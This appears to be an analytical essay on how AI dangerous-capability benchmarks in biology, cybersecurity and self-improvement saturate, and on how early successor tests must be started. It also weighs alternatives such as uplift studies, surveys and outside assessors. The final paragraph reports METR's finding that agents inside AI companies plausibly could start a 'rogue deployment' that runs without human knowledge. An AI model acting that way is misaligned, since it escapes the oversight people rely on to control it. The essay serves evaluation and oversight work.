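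The newest card relies on similar exercises. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2 but asks what higher number would have put it above that threshold. Without a stated limit, nobody can forecast when the results of such an exercise will stop being reassuring.

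Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgment of risk. This makes the company less dependent on any one test, but also makes its decisions harder for outsiders to check.

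### Cybersecurity

OpenAI's safety policy has two levels for each kind of danger, High and Critical. In August 2025, OpenAI decided to treat its GPT-5 reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, from March 2026, describes the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High capability in cybersecurity. By September, GPT-6 Astra had become the company's first model to reach the Critical level in that field (OpenAI, 2026). A team that began building a test for the Critical level when GPT-5.4 came out would have had about six months to finish it.

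In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still placed all three models in the GPT-5.6 family below High, the lower of the two levels, for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has separate sets of tests for High and Critical in biology, but only for Critical in cybersecurity and only for High in self-improvement. A company has little reason to keep testing for a level it already assumes its models have reached.

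Opus 4.6 had also saturated Anthropic's cybersecurity tests by February, Mowshowitz reported. Mythos 5.1 is officially still in the lower of two tiers, where a large attack needs human help, but Anthropic writes that the model is getting closer to the higher tier, where it could run whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic says it has not yet seen new methods from Mythos 5.1.

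On ExploitBench, one of its current tests, a model can earn partial credit, up to 16 marks, for each of 41 software flaws. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8. People had already found and fixed these flaws, so the score gives only indirect evidence about new methods.

On a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher tier for manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. When a model scores high on a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability, the company may still be unable to tell whether the model has that capability.

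### When to start the next test

A team can use the formula that relates scores to capability to estimate how early it has to start. Suppose the best model scores 10% on draft tasks when design begins, the slope is 4, and the team needs nine months to write the tasks, check them and measure human performance. The log-odds of the score rise by the slope times the growth rate times the years elapsed. They start at −2.20 and rise by 4 × 0.55 × 0.75 = 1.65 at the slower growth rate, or by 3.30 at the faster one.

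| | Growth of 0.55 | Growth of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score when design begins | 10% | 10% |
| Best score at release, nine months later | 37% | 75% |
| Time from start of design to 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
| Time left after release if the limit is 50% | 3 months | none (3 months too late) |
| Time from start of design to 90% | 24 months | 12 months |

At the faster rate, the test could have ruled out danger only before the team finished it. Even at the slower rate, a small test might never be able to do so. With 50 tasks, a score of 37% on the day of release has a 95% interval from about 23% to 50%, so the upper end is already at the limit. With 200 tasks, the upper end would be about 43%.

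To avoid a gap, the successor has to be ready when the current test reaches its limit. If L is the limit, B the building time in years, a the slope and g the growth rate, the team should start the successor when the best score on the current test is

σ( ln(L/(1 − L)) − a·g·B ).

With a limit of 50% and nine months of building, the team has to begin the second test when the best score on the first reaches 16% at a growth rate of 0.55, or 3.6% at 1.1. At the slower rate, the best score reaches 16% three months after work on the first test begins, which is six months before its release. At the faster rate, the team would have to begin the second test three months before the first, which in practice means skipping the first and building a harder one.

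The longer the successor should last, the harder it must be. For it to be useful for a full year after a nine-month build, the best score at the start of design has to be about 2% at the slower rate and 0.05% at the faster one, or about one success in 2,200 attempts. The designers could not measure a score that low directly, so they would also need some easier tasks.

A company also has to allow for progress between rounds of tests. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated capability trends to cover the following six months as well as the model itself. In the example, if scores must stay below 50% for another six months, a model can score at most 25% today at the slower rate of progress, or 10% at the faster one. At the faster rate, the score on the first test is already at the 10% limit on the day design begins.

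These dates depend on a growth rate that nobody knows in advance. Planning for the slower rate risks a period with no working test. Planning for the faster rate may mean spending money on a test before anyone needs it, but it is safer for a test that guards against serious harm, because past forecasts were more often too low than too high.

### Whether benchmarks can keep up

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, made a forecast in a personal capacity in early 2026. He thinks that if progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 it is likely that no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

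In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA had cost about $100,000. Adding 50 new 32-hour tasks to METR's suite and having two people complete each one would take 3,200 hours of specialist work (50 × 2 × 32). Chan estimates that this step alone would cost more than $1 million, or over $310 an hour. Estimating a model's time horizon to within about 20% either way would take roughly 700 well-chosen tasks. At the same task length and hourly rate, their human baselines would require 44,800 hours and about $14 million.

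Chan also points out that some steps have to happen one after another, so a benchmark may saturate before its creators finish it. With more money, twenty specialists could complete the 3,200 hours in four weeks, but someone must first write the tasks, test them and find suitable specialists.

The formula gives a rough check on Chan's date. A test with a slope of 4 and a limit of 50% can still rule out a dangerous capability in June 2027 only if the best score in December 2026 is below 25% at the slower growth rate, or below 10% at the faster one. Of the six biology tests in the table, only the DNA design test could meet this condition, and Anthropic is about to drop it. CoBench has a better chance because its limit is 85%, so at the slower rate it would still be usable in June if the best score in December were below about 65%. Chan's forecast therefore looks plausible, but a single test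 with a high limit could prove it wrong.

Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI are more hopeful about benchmarks in general. Adamczewski accepts that costs will rise as tasks become more impressive, but expects knowing what AI can do to become more valuable too. If every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with a working benchmark would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggests judging spending on benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue. Chan's million dollars is small by that standard, at 0.01% of a $10 billion annual budget.

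Adamczewski and Burnham also see ways to save time. Adamczewski thinks three engineers would have sped up work on MirrorCode a lot. Many mathematicians can write problems for Epoch's collection of unsolved problems at the same time, although Burnham's review of every problem limits the pace. Adamczewski reluctantly guesses that AI tools double the speed of this work. Neither has found AI good at thinking of suitable tasks.

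In the planning example, doubling the team's speed would exactly offset the effect of faster growth on the best score at release. If the team needs four and a half months to build the test instead of nine, that score is 37% even at a growth rate of 1.1. The score then reaches 50% in six weeks, compared with three months with slower growth. If AI doubles the speed of only half the work, building takes nearly seven months and the score at release is 57%, which is already too high.

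Burnham's advice to release a few trial tasks first also helps, but a small trial can be misleading. If the best model solves none of ten representative tasks, its true success rate could still be 26%, which would reach 50% in less than six months at the slower rate of progress. For the team to be reasonably sure that a nine-month project will finish in time, the model would have to fail all of 18 tasks at the slower rate, or all of 83 at the faster one. Burnham would take the trial tasks from the hard end of the planned range, but failures on those would be less informative because the model might already be able to do the easier ones.

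Some useful tests take far less than nine months to build. At a staff gathering, Epoch AI employees laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of furniture, then asked models which step in the manual first used each part. Top models got about 40% right. Epoch concludes that one person can still make an interesting benchmark in a week if it involves images. For text-only tests, it advises accepting longer tasks, answers that are harder to grade, or problems that human experts can't solve.

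Burnham and Adamczewski mostly discuss benchmarks as a way to learn what AI can do, whereas Chan focuses on showing what it can't do. Burnham is right that a benchmark can be informative even if models saturate it on release. But a company that needs to rule out a danger would get no reassurance from that benchmark, even after nine months of work on it. Chan adds that if models keep improving, they will eventually be dangerous, and then no accurate test can show otherwise. Building benchmarks faster would not solve that problem, though it could reveal it sooner.

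### Alternatives to benchmarks

Companies and outside researchers can also gather other kinds of evidence. The table compares five of them.

| Method | Delay | Main cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift study | months | participants, including some who work without AI | how much a model helps people with a task |
| Unsolved problems | short once the problems exist | finding suitable problems | abilities beyond those of human experts |
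| Human grading | days to months | experts' time | quality of work that no program can grade |
| Expert survey | days to weeks | little | what informed people believe |
| Outside assessors with inside access | weeks to months | skilled staff and the company's cooperation | whether private evidence supports a company's claims |

An uplift study compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. It measures the effect that matters most for misuse by beginners, but the models it tests are soon out of date. Suppose a study takes six months and the model it tests scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 4. By the time the results appear, the best model would score 75% at the slower growth rate or 90% at the faster one. A finding of no uplift would be weak evidence about the newer model.

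These studies are also getting harder to run. METR (2026) had to change its study of software developers, partly because developers held back work that they expected AI to speed up. Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most makes the measured benefit too small. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures their productivity.

A benchmark of unsolved problems can take a long time to saturate. GPT-6 Astra solved only two of the 68 open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. But a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability needs tasks that are easier than the dangerous activity, and unsolved problems may be much harder. A model that fails to prove a famous conjecture might still be able to replace an expert in a weapons programme. Each problem also stops being a useful test once it is solved, because the solution can enter later models'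 training data.

Human graders can judge longer and less tidy work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same rules as the students' work. Epoch suggests using other existing systems, such as peer review and writing contests, though testers would have to wait for each review or contest. Adamczewski notes that human grading was once far too expensive for benchmarks with a thousand answers, but becomes reasonable when a single run costs tens of thousands of dollars and produces one large piece of work.

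Ordinary office work can also reveal weaknesses that benchmarks miss. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capability index. This is some evidence that these models can't fully automate such jobs, but a model that falls short of a good employee can still be dangerous in a narrower field.

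Surveys are the quickest option, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reported a survey in which technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR suspects that even the staff's estimates of their own gains were too high. Outsiders may also distrust a survey that decides whether a company can release a product, because the staff who answer it have a stake in the outcome.

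Outside assessors can examine internal models and data. For Mythos 5.1, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed an Anthropic employee, and used a source it could not disclose. But METR did not aim to check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policy, and much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic. Anthropic also redacted key evidence from METR's later study of the company's research speed.

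Government testers can provide another check. Mowshowitz's review of the Mythos 5.2 card covers testing by the UK AI Security Institute as part of the model's alignment assessment.

Outside assessors can also look at how companies use their models, which benchmark scores do not capture. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about their use. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main finding was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.
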